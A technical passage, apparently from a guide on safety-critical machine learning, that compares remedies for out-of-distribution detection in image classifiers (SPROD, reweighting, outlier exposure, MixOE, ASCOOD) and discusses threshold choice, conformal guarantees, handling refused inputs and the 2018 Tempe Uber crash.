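The easiest remedy is to try another standard score, but an improved version of a weak score may still be weak. Regmi proposes i-ODIN, which shifts only the colour value with the strongest effect on confidence, whereas ODIN shifts every pixel. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and unknown objects from CIFAR-100, i-ODIN lowered the FPR95 from ODIN's 77.0% to 61.3%, but plain softmax confidence did better, at 53.1%.

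### Refining the class averages

One simple feature-based score is the distance from a new image's features to the nearest class *prototype*, which is the average of the features of that class's training images. If most training photographs of waterbirds show water, the waterbird prototype lies close to images of water, and a photograph of an empty lake may be closer to it than one of a waterbird on land.

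SPROD (spurious-aware prototype refinement), the method that Zohrabi and colleagues compared with 11 existing scores, gives such rare groups their own prototypes. It first scales the features of every training image to length 1, then works in three stages:

1. **Average each class.** This gives one prototype per class.
2. **Find the misfits.** Assign every training image to the nearest prototype. For each class, compute one average for the images assigned correctly and another for each wrong class that attracted some of its images.
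3. **Regroup.** Move each image to the nearest prototype of its own class and compute the averages again.

The detector then rejects images that are too far from every prototype. Suppose the network represents an image with two numbers. The first is 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for no bird. The second is 2 for a water background and −2 for a land background. For each kind of bird, 90 of the 100 training images have the matching background. Without scaling to length 1, the initial prototypes are (1, 1.6) for waterbirds and (−1, −1.6) for landbirds.

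| Image | Features | Distance before refinement | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | 2.04 | 0 |
| Empty lake | (0, 2) | 1.08 | 1 |

Before refinement, a detector that accepts 95% of known birds has to accept some at a distance of 2.04, so it also accepts the lake. SPROD identifies the waterbirds on land because they lie closer to the landbird prototype, and gives them their own prototype at (1, −2). Every known bird is now at distance 0, so the detector can use a stricter threshold and reject the lake. The improvement comes from the threshold, since the lake's distance has hardly changed.

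SPROD needs the features and class labels of the training images. It needs no background labels or examples of unknown inputs, and it has no settings to tune. Zohrabi and colleagues report that, averaged over their test sets, its AUROC was 4.8 points higher and its FPR95 9.4 points lower than the second-best method's. The tests vary so much in difficulty that these averages are a poor guide to the result on any one of them. The nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 58.4% over the five datasets, so if it was the second-best method, SPROD still missed about 49% of unknown inputs.

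The method also depends on the first prototypes misclassifying the rare images. If the background values in the example are 1 and −1, a waterbird on land lies 1.80 from its own prototype and 2.01 from the landbird one. SPROD therefore finds no misclassified images and adds no prototypes, but the detector still accepts the empty lake, which is only 1.02 from a prototype. SPROD can also add a prototype it shouldn't, because it sets no minimum group size. One photograph of a boat mislabelled as a landbird could become a prototype and lead the detector to accept other boats.

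Zohrabi and colleagues designed SPROD for a pretrained backbone that has not been retrained on the product's classes, and they found that such retraining generally made detection worse. A supplier with a retrained classifier can run the original backbone beside it, but this requires a second network pass for every image. SPROD cannot add features that the backbone lacks, so it helps with spurious inputs but is less likely to help with an unknown bird that differs only in a detail the backbone does not capture.

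### Breaking the link with the surroundings

If a different score is not enough, the supplier can retrain the classifier to rely less on the surroundings. Zhang and Ranganath (2023) present a method called *nuisance-aware detection* in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The developer names the environmental feature, or *nuisance*, in advance.

Let $y$ be the class of a training image and $z$ its nuisance, such as a water or land background. The method gives the image the weight

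$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid z)}$$

Suppose a set of 1,000 photographs is half waterbirds and half landbirds, with 90% of each on the matching background. Each of the 450 waterbirds on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each of the 50 waterbirds on land gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, so each group counts as 250 photographs. Landbirds are weighted the same way. The background then no longer predicts the class, and relying on it no longer lowers the training loss.

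Zhang and Ranganath recommend reweighting alone for scores based on the classifier's output, such as softmax confidence. For scores based on features, they add a penalty, because the network may still record the background in its features even if its answer no longer depends on it. The training loss becomes

$$L = L_w + \lambda\, I(z;\, r(x), y)$$

where $L_w$ is the reweighted classification loss and $r(x)$ stands for the features. The *mutual information* $I$ measures how much the features and the label together reveal about the nuisance. To estimate it, a second model, the *critic*, tries to predict the background from the features and the label. The better it does, the larger the penalty.

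The critic needs the label because the features may reveal the background only when combined with it. For example, a feature might record only whether the bird matches its background. This feature has the same value for a waterbird on water and a landbird on land, so the critic can't predict the background from it without the label, which gives the type of bird.

The penalty must also use the reweighted data, because in the original data almost anything that identifies a waterbird also helps predict a water background. A network that had to remove all such information would lose much of what it needs to recognise the bird.

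On Waterbirds with 70% of birds on the matching background, reweighting raised the AUROC of the energy score from 82.1% to 86.9%. Zhang and Ranganath call this statistically significant, though the gain is only a little over twice its standard error and comes from four training runs. Reweighting with the penalty generally improved the Mahalanobis score, except on coloured digits and the more strongly correlated version of CelebA, where the results varied widely between runs. All these results are AUROCs, so a supplier still has to measure the miss rate at its own threshold.

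Their paper also explains why the training methods that Ming and colleagues tried had so little effect. Those experiments defined each environment by the background alone. Group DRO, for example, could give more weight to photographs with water, but waterbirds still made up most of them. The weights $w$ do change the mix of birds within each background.

Reweighting has a limit because it imitates a training set in which background and class are unrelated. Ming and colleagues trained on such a set, and their energy detector still missed 59.9% of the empty scenes. The penalty is meant to remove the remaining background information, but the features still contained some of it in Zhang and Ranganath's tests with $\lambda = 1$.

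Reweighting takes little more computation than ordinary training. The penalty takes much more because the developer has to update the critic after every training step. Neither change slows down the finished classifier. When background labels are missing, the outer border of each image can stand in for the background if the object is in the centre. This worked about as well as the true labels on Waterbirds, but developers still can't treat a nuisance that nobody has thought of.

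### Training on outliers

*Outlier exposure* adds images from outside the known classes to the training data and trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. Let $p$ be its probabilities for a known image with label $y$, and $p'$ its probabilities for an outlier. A common loss for $C$ classes is

$$L = -\log p_y \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p'_k$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the model gives an outlier the same probability, $1/C$, for every class. With two classes and $\lambda = 1$, an outlier with probabilities of 95% and 5% adds 1.52 to the loss, and one with 50% and 50% adds 0.69. The derivative of the second term with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $\lambda(p'_k - 1/C)$, so training lowers the logits of classes whose probability is above $1/C$.

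Regmi writes the second term as $\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k + \log C$ but derives the gradient of the version above. Regmi's written version has almost no gradient when the classifier is nearly certain about an outlier, which is when the classifier most needs correcting, so the version above is the better one to implement.

What a classifier learns from outlier exposure depends on the outliers supplied. In Regmi's tests, using the same score, outlier exposure reduced a car classifier's average FPR95 on conventional inputs from 6.1% after ordinary training to 0.05%. On unknown types of car, the FPR95 fell only from 61.1% to 60.3%. A network can learn to separate cars from other scenes without learning the details that separate one type of car from another.

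Results on spurious inputs were mixed. With car photographs as outliers, the FPR95 on Waterbirds was 33.3%, compared with 60.4% for softmax confidence after ordinary training. On CelebA, the detector missed all the bald men. The score may be the cause. Regmi used ODIN in his other tests of outlier exposure on CelebA, and ODIN also missed all of them after ordinary training.

Car photographs may also be poor outliers for a bird classifier because they may not show the lakes and woods it associates with birds. Training on them would then do little to reduce its reliance on those backgrounds. A supplier whose detector accepts boats on lakes should include photographs of other objects on lakes among its outliers.

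The main drawback of outlier exposure is lower accuracy on known classes in unfamiliar conditions. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Li and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10 points. A supplier who uses it therefore has to remeasure both false refusals and accuracy on such images.

### Blending outliers with known images

An unknown type of car looks more like a known car than like a landscape. *MixOE* tries to produce more useful training examples by blending a known image $x$ with an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$. It blends their target probabilities in the same proportion:

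$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = m\,y + (1-m)\,u$$

Here $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $u$ gives every class the probability $1/C$. For a classifier with 150 car classes, a blend with $m = 0.7$ has a target of 70.2% for the correct class and 0.2% for each of the others. The classifier should therefore gradually become less certain as an image moves away from a known class.

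In Regmi's tests, MixOE lowered the FPR95 on unknown cars to 42.0%, from 58.2% for softmax confidence after ordinary training. On unknown aircraft, it raised the FPR95 from 63.8% to 70.6%, and its results varied by about 12 points between training runs. Both tests used SUN, a set of scene images, as the source of outliers. These mixed results do not show that blending solves the fine-grained problem, and a supplier should try several sources of outliers before relying on it.

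MixOE can also worsen results on the easier tests. Its FPR95 was 52.1% on CIFAR-10 and 68.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 29.9% and 57.5% for softmax confidence after ordinary training.

### Making outliers from the training images

ASCOOD, Regmi's own method, needs no supplied outliers for training. It damages the object in each training photograph and tries to leave the surroundings as they were. In its main form, it has four steps:

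1. **Find the influential pixels.** Compute the gradient $G$ of the correct class's logit with respect to the image. Keep the largest values, usually the top 10%, and set the rest to zero. Call the result $G_{\text{inv}}$.
2. **Add the gradient to the image.** The outlier is $x' = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{inv}}$. If $\alpha$ is large enough, this destroys the shape of the bird but leaves most of the lake intact.
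3. **Standardise the features.** For every image, subtract the mean $\mu_h$ of its own features, divide by their standard deviation $\sigma_h$ and multiply by a fixed number $\sigma$.
4. **Train on both images.** The classifier learns the correct class for $x$ and equal probabilities for $x'$, with a loss of the same form as outlier exposure.

The gradient locates the object poorly early in training, so for Waterbirds Regmi starts with $\alpha = 300$, which damages the image heavily, and lowers it steadily to 30. This schedule gave an FPR95 of 11.4%, compared with 17.9% with $\alpha$ fixed at 300 and 17.3% with $\alpha$ fixed at 30.

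The third step limits overconfidence. The standardised features are

$$\tilde{h} = \sigma\,\frac{h - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}, \qquad \lVert\tilde{h}\rVert = \sigma\sqrt{m-1}$$

where $m$ is now the number of features. With 512 features and $\sigma = 0.5$, the feature vector has a length of 11.3 for every image. The network can no longer become more confident just by making the features larger, which is how a ReLU network becomes almost certain about inputs far from its training data. In the car test, the FPR95 was 40.8% with standardised features and 54.9% with unmodified ones. Dividing the features by their length, another way to make all vectors equally long, gave 51.9%.

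### Why adding works better than subtracting

Adding or subtracting a large multiple of the gradient destroys the object, but the classifier's confidence about the damaged image differs between the two. For a small $\alpha$, adding the gradient raises the correct class's logit by about $\alpha \lVert G_{\text{inv}}\rVert^2$, and subtracting it lowers the logit by the same amount. This approximation can fail for large $\alpha$, and Regmi claims only that the direction of the effect roughly holds.

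Suppose a classifier with 150 car classes gives a photograph a logit of 10 for the correct car and 0 for every other car. Adding the gradient to the photograph raises the correct car's logit to 18, while subtracting it lowers the logit to 2. The classifier then gives the correct car a probability of almost 100% in the first damaged image, but only 4.7% in the second. The gradient of the outlier loss, $p'_k - 1/C$, is 0.993 for the first image and 0.041 for the second. The first image therefore produces a correction about 24 times as large, because the classifier still has to learn that it is an outlier.

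The car results fit this explanation. Adding the gradient gave an FPR95 of 40.8%, and subtracting it gave 60.2%, slightly worse than softmax confidence after ordinary training. Shuffling the influential pixels, a third way to destroy the object, gave 63.8%. For aircraft, the FPR95 was 47.9% with addition and 50.2% with subtraction, a difference well within the variation between runs. Addition had a clearer advantage in AUROC, at 89.8% compared with 83.6%.

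The argument is weaker when there are only two classes. Subtracting the gradient from a picture of a waterbird can raise the probability of landbird, so the classifier may still give a confident answer for the damaged image.

### Results by kind of input

Regmi reports the lowest FPR95 for ASCOOD in all six of his main tests. But he changes both the training and the detection score, so comparing ASCOOD with softmax confidence after ordinary training mixes the two effects. In his supplement, he also reports results for softmax confidence on the ASCOOD classifiers, which show how much the training contributes.

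| Unknown inputs | Ordinary training, softmax | ASCOOD, softmax | ASCOOD, chosen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, spurious | 60.4% | 24.1% | 11.4% (ODIN) |
| CelebA, spurious | 56.0% | 49.6% | 42.6% (ODIN) |
| Aircraft, fine-grained | 63.8% | 53.0% | 47.9% (NNGuide) |
| Car, fine-grained | 58.2% | 51.4% | 40.8% (Relation) |
| CIFAR-100, conventional | 57.5% | 33.1% | 29.9% (SCALE) |
| CIFAR-10, conventional | 29.9% | 9.2% | 7.7% (SCALE) |

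Changing the training alone lowers the miss rate in every test, with the largest improvements on Waterbirds and the two CIFAR sets and much smaller ones on CelebA, aircraft and cars. For cars, more than half of the improvement appears only with Relation, a score that compares a new image with the training images. Relation had an FPR95 of 56.3% after ordinary training, so this improvement comes from combining Relation with the changed training.

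The aircraft result is less impressive next to the best scores on an ordinary classifier. The energy score reached 51.2% without special training, and ASCOOD's 47.9% differs from that by less than the variation between runs. ASCOOD's aircraft classifier missed only 0.55% of conventional inputs, but outlier exposure missed 0.54%. Ordinary outlier exposure may be enough for a supplier whose only problem is conventional inputs.

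The Waterbirds test also suits ASCOOD because the test's spurious inputs are empty scenes, and ASCOOD trains on familiar scenes in which it has destroyed the bird. An image of a boat on a lake contains an intact object that the classifier has never seen, so a supplier cannot infer the miss rate for boats from the 11.4% miss rate for empty scenes.

None of the four results on spurious and fine-grained inputs would satisfy the model requirement, which allows miss rates of 10% and 20% respectively. FPR95 is also measured at 5% false refusals, while the requirement allows only 2% overall. With the invented encounter rates for the speed-limit reader, cutting the fine-grained miss rate from 58.2% to 40.8% would lower dangerous events of that kind from 2.9 to 2.0 per million hours, and those remaining events alone would use up the whole budget.

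### One method with several recipes

Regmi presents ASCOOD as a unified approach to all three kinds of OOD input. The general idea is the same throughout, but he makes the outliers differently for different classifiers. Only the Waterbirds, aircraft and car results in the table use gradient addition. For CelebA he adds random noise to the images, for CIFAR-100 he shuffles the most influential pixels, and for CIFAR-10 he shuffles pixels chosen at random.

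Gradient addition works on the other three datasets, though less well. Its best FPR95 was 46.6% on CelebA, 39.2% on CIFAR-100 and 9.3% on CIFAR-10, all lower than the rates for softmax confidence after ordinary training. A supplier could therefore start with gradient addition for any classifier, but would still have to choose $\alpha$, which Regmi sets to 0.1 for aircraft and cars and to values hundreds of times larger for Waterbirds.

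Training uses no examples of unknown inputs, but the supplier still needs some to tune the detection score, as with the post-hoc methods. For Waterbirds, CelebA and both CIFAR classifiers, the final recipe for making outliers has the lowest FPR95 on the test images in the supplement. If the recipe was chosen on that basis, the published miss rates are somewhat optimistic, because the same images were used to select the method and to test it.

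Small changes to the recipe can undo the benefit:

- On Waterbirds, changing one training setting, apparently the feature scale $\sigma$, from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the FPR95 from 11.4% to 34.0%. At 2.5 it was 51.8%, with a standard deviation of 31 points between runs.
- On cars, increasing another setting from 1 to 10 reduced the AUROC from 91.9% to 50.0%, which is chance.
- On aircraft, replacing the uniform-output loss with one based on energy raised the FPR95 for conventional inputs from 0.55% to 84.6%.

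ASCOOD was also not the best method in a larger conventional test with 100 ImageNet classes. Its average FPR95 was 23.1%, while NPOS, which creates artificial outliers in the features instead of the pixels, reached 16.8%. The NPOS result appears in the supplement but not in the main paper's comparison for that dataset.

Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by at most 0.6 points on the six datasets in the table and rose by more than a point on aircraft and cars. Regmi does not report accuracy on covariate-shifted images, where Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure reduced it. The CelebA recipe is particularly concerning because it trains the classifier to be uncertain about noisy photographs of people with known hair colours, and noise is a covariate shift that the product may need to handle.

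All these ASCOOD results come from Regmi's own experiments. His code is public, so a supplier can first reproduce a published result and then train several copies of its own classifier. It needs several because a setting that works once may fail with another random start.

### Matching the remedy to the failed test

The table lists remedies from cheaper to more expensive. A supplier should stop as soon as the detector meets every limit.

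| Failed test | What to try | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional inputs | Another score, then outlier exposure | A tuning set, then varied outlier images |
| Empty but familiar scenes | SPROD, then reweighting, then ASCOOD | Features and labels, then a named nuisance, then retraining and a tuning set |
| Unknown objects in familiar surroundings | SPROD, then reweighting, then outlier exposure | The same data, then photographs of other objects in those surroundings |
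| Unknown classes that resemble known ones | Another score, then MixOE or ASCOOD, then an extra class for known look-alikes | A tuning set, then retraining, then images of the look-alikes |
| Known classes in new conditions, wrongly refused | More training images from those conditions, and removal of any outliers that resemble them | Labelled images of the known classes |

After any change, the supplier has to set the threshold again and rerun all the tests, including those the detector passed before, because fixing one failure can cause another. For the car classifier, adding the gradient instead of subtracting it lowered the FPR95 for unknown cars from 60.2% to 40.8%, but raised the FPR95 for conventional inputs from 2.0% to 4.3%. If the limit for conventional inputs had been 3%, the changed detector would have failed that test, and the supplier would have missed the failure by repeating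 only the fine-grained test.

The final run also needs images that were not used to choose the remedy. If a supplier tries ten remedies on the same 200 photographs and keeps the one with the lowest miss rate, that remedy may have done best partly by luck.

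## Setting the threshold and handling refused inputs

After a detector passes its tests, developers still have to choose a threshold for daily use and decide what the system does with each input it refuses. Both decisions depend on how common out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are. OOD inputs may make up one in a thousand inputs in daily use, even if the test set contained thousands of them.

### A million inputs a day

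Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are OOD. If the threshold accepts 95% of the 999,000 valid inputs, the detector wrongly refuses the other 49,950 each day. The table adds three miss rates: the 74% that Ming and colleagues measured on empty Waterbirds scenes, the 11.4% that Regmi reached on such scenes by retraining, and zero.

| | 74% missed | 11.4% missed | None missed |
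|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs accepted | 740 | 114 | 0 |
| OOD inputs refused | 260 | 886 | 1,000 |
| Valid inputs refused | 49,950 | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| **Share of refusals that are OOD** | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The lower miss rate prevents 626 misses a day, a large gain in safety. But people who review refused inputs will hardly notice the difference, because about 98 in 100 are still valid. Even a detector with no misses would raise the share of correct refusals to only 2.0%. The false refusals result from the threshold and the large number of valid inputs, so only a more lenient threshold or better separation of the scores can reduce them.

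### Weighing the two errors

Let $r$ be the false refusal rate and $m$ the miss rate at threshold $\lambda$, and let $c_F$ and $c_M$ be the costs of one false refusal and one miss. The daily cost is

$$C(\lambda) = 999{,}000\; r(\lambda)\, c_F + 1{,}000\; m(\lambda)\, c_M$$

Accepting every input costs $1{,}000\,c_M$, and a detector is worth running only if it costs less. With a 74% miss rate, the detector makes 49,950 false refusals and prevents 260 misses, or 192 false refusals per prevented miss. If a miss is 100 times as costly as a false refusal, this detector at this threshold is worse than no detector. With an 11.4% miss rate, it makes 56 false refusals per prevented miss and is worth running at that cost ratio.

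Moving the threshold changes the number of extra false refusals for each extra OOD input caught. The last column gives this number for each move from the row above or, in the first row, from accepting everything. For illustration, we assume that the scores of valid and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same variance and means 2.85 standard deviations apart, which reproduces the 11.4% miss rate at 5% false refusals.

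| False refusal rate | Valid inputs refused | OOD inputs missed | Price of each extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 595 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 300 | 30 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 114 | 215 |
| 20% | 199,800 | 22 | 1,630 |

Of these four thresholds, the best is the strictest one whose price is below $c_M/c_F$. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false refusal, that is the threshold with 1% false refusals. If it costs 1,000 times as much, it is the one with 5%. With a continuous choice, the best threshold is the score $s$ at which

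$$\frac{p(s \mid \text{OOD})}{p(s \mid \text{ID})} = \frac{999{,}000\; c_F}{1{,}000\; c_M}$$

The right-hand side contains the numbers of valid and OOD inputs, so the answer depends on how common OOD inputs are, which suppliers rarely know well. If OOD inputs were ten times as common, every value in the table calculated from these numbers would fall to about a tenth. A supplier should therefore repeat the calculation for the lowest and highest plausible frequencies.

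When a miss can injure someone, the supplier first discards every threshold that breaks the safety requirement's limits for even one kind of OOD input, then uses costs to choose among the rest. If no threshold remains, the supplier has to improve the detector.

### Choosing data for the threshold

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared four kinds of data for tuning the thresholds of 24 detectors. They tested each detector against nine threats: three sets of new classes, three kinds of altered images and three attacks that change images to fool the classifier. A refusal counted as correct if the classifier's answer was wrong.

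Thresholds worked best when tuned on ordinary images and examples of the threat being tested. Adding examples of the eight other threats made the results worse. Without examples of the tested threat, tuning on ordinary images alone worked at least as well as adding the other eight. For the speed-limit reader, a few hundred photographs of roadside advertisements are therefore likely to be more useful for tuning than a large collection of unrelated pictures.

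The usual rule of accepting 95% of valid inputs also did worse than an optimised threshold on measures that balance the two errors. One such measure, the *g-mean*, is $\sqrt{(1-m)(1-r)}$ in the notation above, and it gives both rates equal weight however rare OOD inputs are. In the example with normal scores, it would choose a threshold with 7.7% misses and 7.7% false refusals, or about 77 misses and 77,000 false refusals a day. That threshold minimises total harm only if a miss is about 1,000 times as harmful as a false refusal. In 116 of 864 early experiments, another common measure, the F1 score, led Dang and colleagues to a threshold that refused every test input.

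### A guarantee for false refusals

The false refusal rate is the easier of the two to guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a method that works with any detection score. The developers set aside $n$ valid *calibration* inputs that they did not use to build the detector. For a new input $x$, they count how many calibration inputs score as low as $x$ or lower and compute the *conformal p-value*

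$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \le S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The system refuses $x$ if $u(x)$ is at most 5%. With 999 calibration inputs, this happens when at most 49 of them score as low as $x$ or lower. A valid new input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the lowest 50 and being refused. The 5% rate holds for any network and any score. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a supplier that wants a false refusal rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration inputs.

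The argument holds only if the new input and the calibration inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Calibration photographs taken in summer are not exchangeable with inputs that arrive in winter, so the false refusal rate in winter may be far above 5%.

The 5% is also only an average over the calibration sets that the supplier might have collected. With one particular set of 999, the true rate usually lies between 3.7% and 6.4%, and it exceeds 5% almost half the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is within 5%, the supplier can refuse only inputs that score no higher than the 39th lowest calibration score, instead of the 50th. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that give this type of guarantee for all thresholds at once, though this sometimes means catching fewer outliers.

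Neither version of the guarantee limits the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy the guarantee by refusing 5% of valid inputs, but it would miss 95% of OOD inputs.

Bates and colleagues also prove that the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets a cut-off based on a whole batch of p-values, can limit the average share of refusals that are false. This may appeal to an operator whose refusals are 98% false, but when OOD inputs are rare, the procedure misses many of them. With the normal scores above, keeping false refusals to 10% of all refusals would mean refusing about 8 valid inputs and 72 OOD inputs a day, and missing the other 928 OOD inputs. Producing p-values small enough to meet the cut-off would also take at least 125,000 calibration inputs. Because the procedure needs the whole batch, it suits an overnight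 check of stored scans better than use in a moving car.

### Why misses have no such guarantee

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined whether any algorithm could also guarantee few misses. They call detection *learnable* if an algorithm can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error, given enough training data from known classes alone. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of known and unknown inputs in a stated collection.

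If the collection contains every conceivable combination, no useful algorithm exists. The difficulty comes from overlap, as when fog makes a hen indistinguishable from a grouse, the known class. Whether the best rule accepts such images depends on how many images of hens the system will receive, and developers can't learn that from photographs of grouse, however many they collect.

Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples. Some gaps belong to known classes and others may belong to unknown ones, and the training data do not show which. Fang and colleagues prove that these gaps can make detection unlearnable even when the detector chooses from a family of rules of limited complexity, which is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable.

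Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when known and unknown images differ clearly in both content and style. For simple fully connected networks, when known and unknown inputs don't overlap, the condition is that the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are so many possible images that the result offers little practical reassurance. The researchers conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reaches similar conclusions when AUROC is the measure of success.

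Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They agree that a lack of overlap between known and unknown inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even for an algorithm that can collect any number of examples. But if every unknown input lies at least a fixed distance from all known ones, a detector can accept only inputs that are closer than that distance to a training example. This rule never accepts an unknown input, and it refuses known inputs less often as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable if known and unknown inputs do not overlap and the probability of one of the two varies smoothly.

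A fixed distance between known and unknown classes is plausible for ducks and boats, but a hen from an unknown class can be closer to a known bird than two known birds are to each other. A supplier also cannot confirm the distance from the known classes alone, because it depends on the unknown ones.

That leaves testing. If a detector refuses all 300 OOD images in a test, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is the value of $p$ that solves

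$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 1.0\%$$

A perfect result on 300 independent images is therefore compatible with ten misses a day in the example. To support a limit of 0.1%, the supplier needs about 3,000 such images without a miss. Both figures hold only for inputs like those in the test, so a test on images of boats on lakes provides no evidence about misses on images of hens.

### What to do with a refused input

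After a refusal, the car still has to drive at some speed, and the patient still needs a diagnosis. Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy that specifies how a system responds to alerts from its monitor, beginning with the immediate action. That action has to finish in the time available:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

| Response | Time it needs | How it can fail |
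|---|---|---|
| Ask for another reading | A fraction of a second for a new video frame, minutes for a new scan | The same object produces the same wrong score |
| Use a simpler fallback | Milliseconds for a stored value | The fallback is out of date or does not cover the case |
| Stop safely | At a gentle 3 m/s², 4.6 seconds and 32 metres from 50 km/h, or 12 seconds and 217 metres from 130 km/h | The car stops somewhere dangerous, or stops for a valid input |
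| Hand over to a person | Seconds if the person is already watching, minutes or hours in a queue | The person is not watching, knows too little or approves by habit |

Taking several readings of an object can reduce errors if the readings are sufficiently independent. Suppose a detector takes three readings and refuses the object only if at least two fall below the threshold. If the readings were independent, a false refusal rate of 5% would fall to 0.7% and a miss rate of 11.4% to 3.6%. Requiring all three to fall below the threshold would cut false refusals to about 0.01% but raise misses to 30%. Successive frames of the same advertisement are far from independent, so the real gain from using them may be close to zero. A picture from another angle or a different type of sensor is more likely to help.

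As a simpler fallback, the speed-limit reader could use the limit stored in its digital map. This is fast and does not depend on the camera. But the map fails at new roadworks, where unfamiliar signs are also most likely to appear, so the engineers should not treat map failures and unfamiliar signs as independent in the hazard budget. Taking the lower of the map's limit and the current speed would be more cautious, but would cause some unnecessary slowing.

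Whether stopping is a safe default depends on where the system is and how often it would stop. An aircraft on final approach cannot stop at all. At the model requirement's limit of 2% false refusals, the speed-limit reader wrongly refuses a known sign about every 75 minutes, and a car that stopped each time would endanger the traffic behind it.

The responses work best when the car tries the fastest first. It can take another reading, then use the map, and slow down or alert the driver only if the map has no entry or differs sharply from what the camera last read.

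### The people who receive the refusals

Sending refused inputs to a human reviewer seems safest, but it can require a large staff. In the daily example with a 74% miss rate, reviewers receive 50,210 refusals. At 30 seconds each, these take 418 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer sees about 960 refusals in a shift, of which five are OOD. With an 11.4% miss rate, the workload is almost the same, but each reviewer sees about 17 OOD inputs.

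A reviewer who marked every refusal as valid without looking would be right 99.5% of the time in the first case, so accuracy is no evidence that reviewers are paying attention. Hodge and colleagues warn that operators come to distrust a system with many false alarms, which seems likely here. If distracted reviewers wrongly release a fifth of the OOD inputs they receive, another 52 reach the system each day. An operator can measure the rate of wrongful release by mixing known OOD images into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

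Reviewers can also start with the lowest-scoring inputs. This helps when time is short, but it delays review of the inputs just below the threshold, which are likely to include many of the spurious and fine-grained ones.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the findings, as quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

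The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the system changed its classification of her several times. According to Smart Cities Dive, these changes left it unable to predict where she was going, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, its automated response could not handle the situation.

A car at 60 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 93 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, so at that speed the first detection would have left ample room to stop and the last one too little. A label that keeps changing is a warning that the classifier cannot identify the object, but the system had no response that turned this uncertainty into braking in time. A rule to slow down for any unidentified object near the car's path could have done so without waiting for the right label.

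Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The new software differed in both recognition and braking, so the company's claim does not show how much a better response alone would have achieved.

Handing over to a person failed too. The operator was watching a video on a mobile device, and less than five months earlier Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The case shows that a person in the driver's seat may be unavailable in the few seconds that matter, so the time allowed for a handover has to include the time it takes to regain that person's attention. It does not show how people react to false alarms.

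### Catching errors or catching novelty

A detector that looks only for unknown classes could work as intended in a self-driving car and still accept a wrong label for a pedestrian, because pedestrians are a known class. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) generalize from this point, arguing that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong answers and that novelty is only a proxy for them. They propose judging every monitor by the classifier errors it catches, as in failure detection, and call this *out-of-model-scope* detection.

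They argue partly that novelty has no clear boundary when conditions change gradually. One of their networks correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary test images, 80.4% after they brightened the images, and 37.9% after they brightened them more. Nobody can say at which brightness the images become OOD, but the network's errors can be counted at each level if the images are labelled.

A perfect novelty detector would refuse every image from a foreign dataset and accept every ordinary one. When simulated using the labels, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most of the 18 tests with new classes, because the classifier also mislabels some ordinary images.

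The argument becomes much stronger when OOD inputs are rare. A classifier with 93% accuracy makes 69,930 errors on the 999,000 valid inputs in the daily example. A perfect novelty detector would stop only the 1,000 wrong answers on OOD inputs, which are 1.4% of all errors. Even if the classifier were 99.9% accurate on valid inputs, the detector would catch only about half of the errors.

Still, the two kinds of error are not equally dangerous to a safety case. Engineers can allow for confusion between known classes, because an ordinary accuracy test measures it, but not for errors on unknown ones. There are other reasons to keep watching for novelty:

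- A set of OOD test images stays valid after retraining, for as long as the list of classes stays the same.
- A correct answer under strange conditions may be luck. Some of the skin diagnoses that Anthony and Kamnitsas examined were right only when a ruler was in the picture.
- An error monitor that reads the classifier's internal features can fail together with the classifier.

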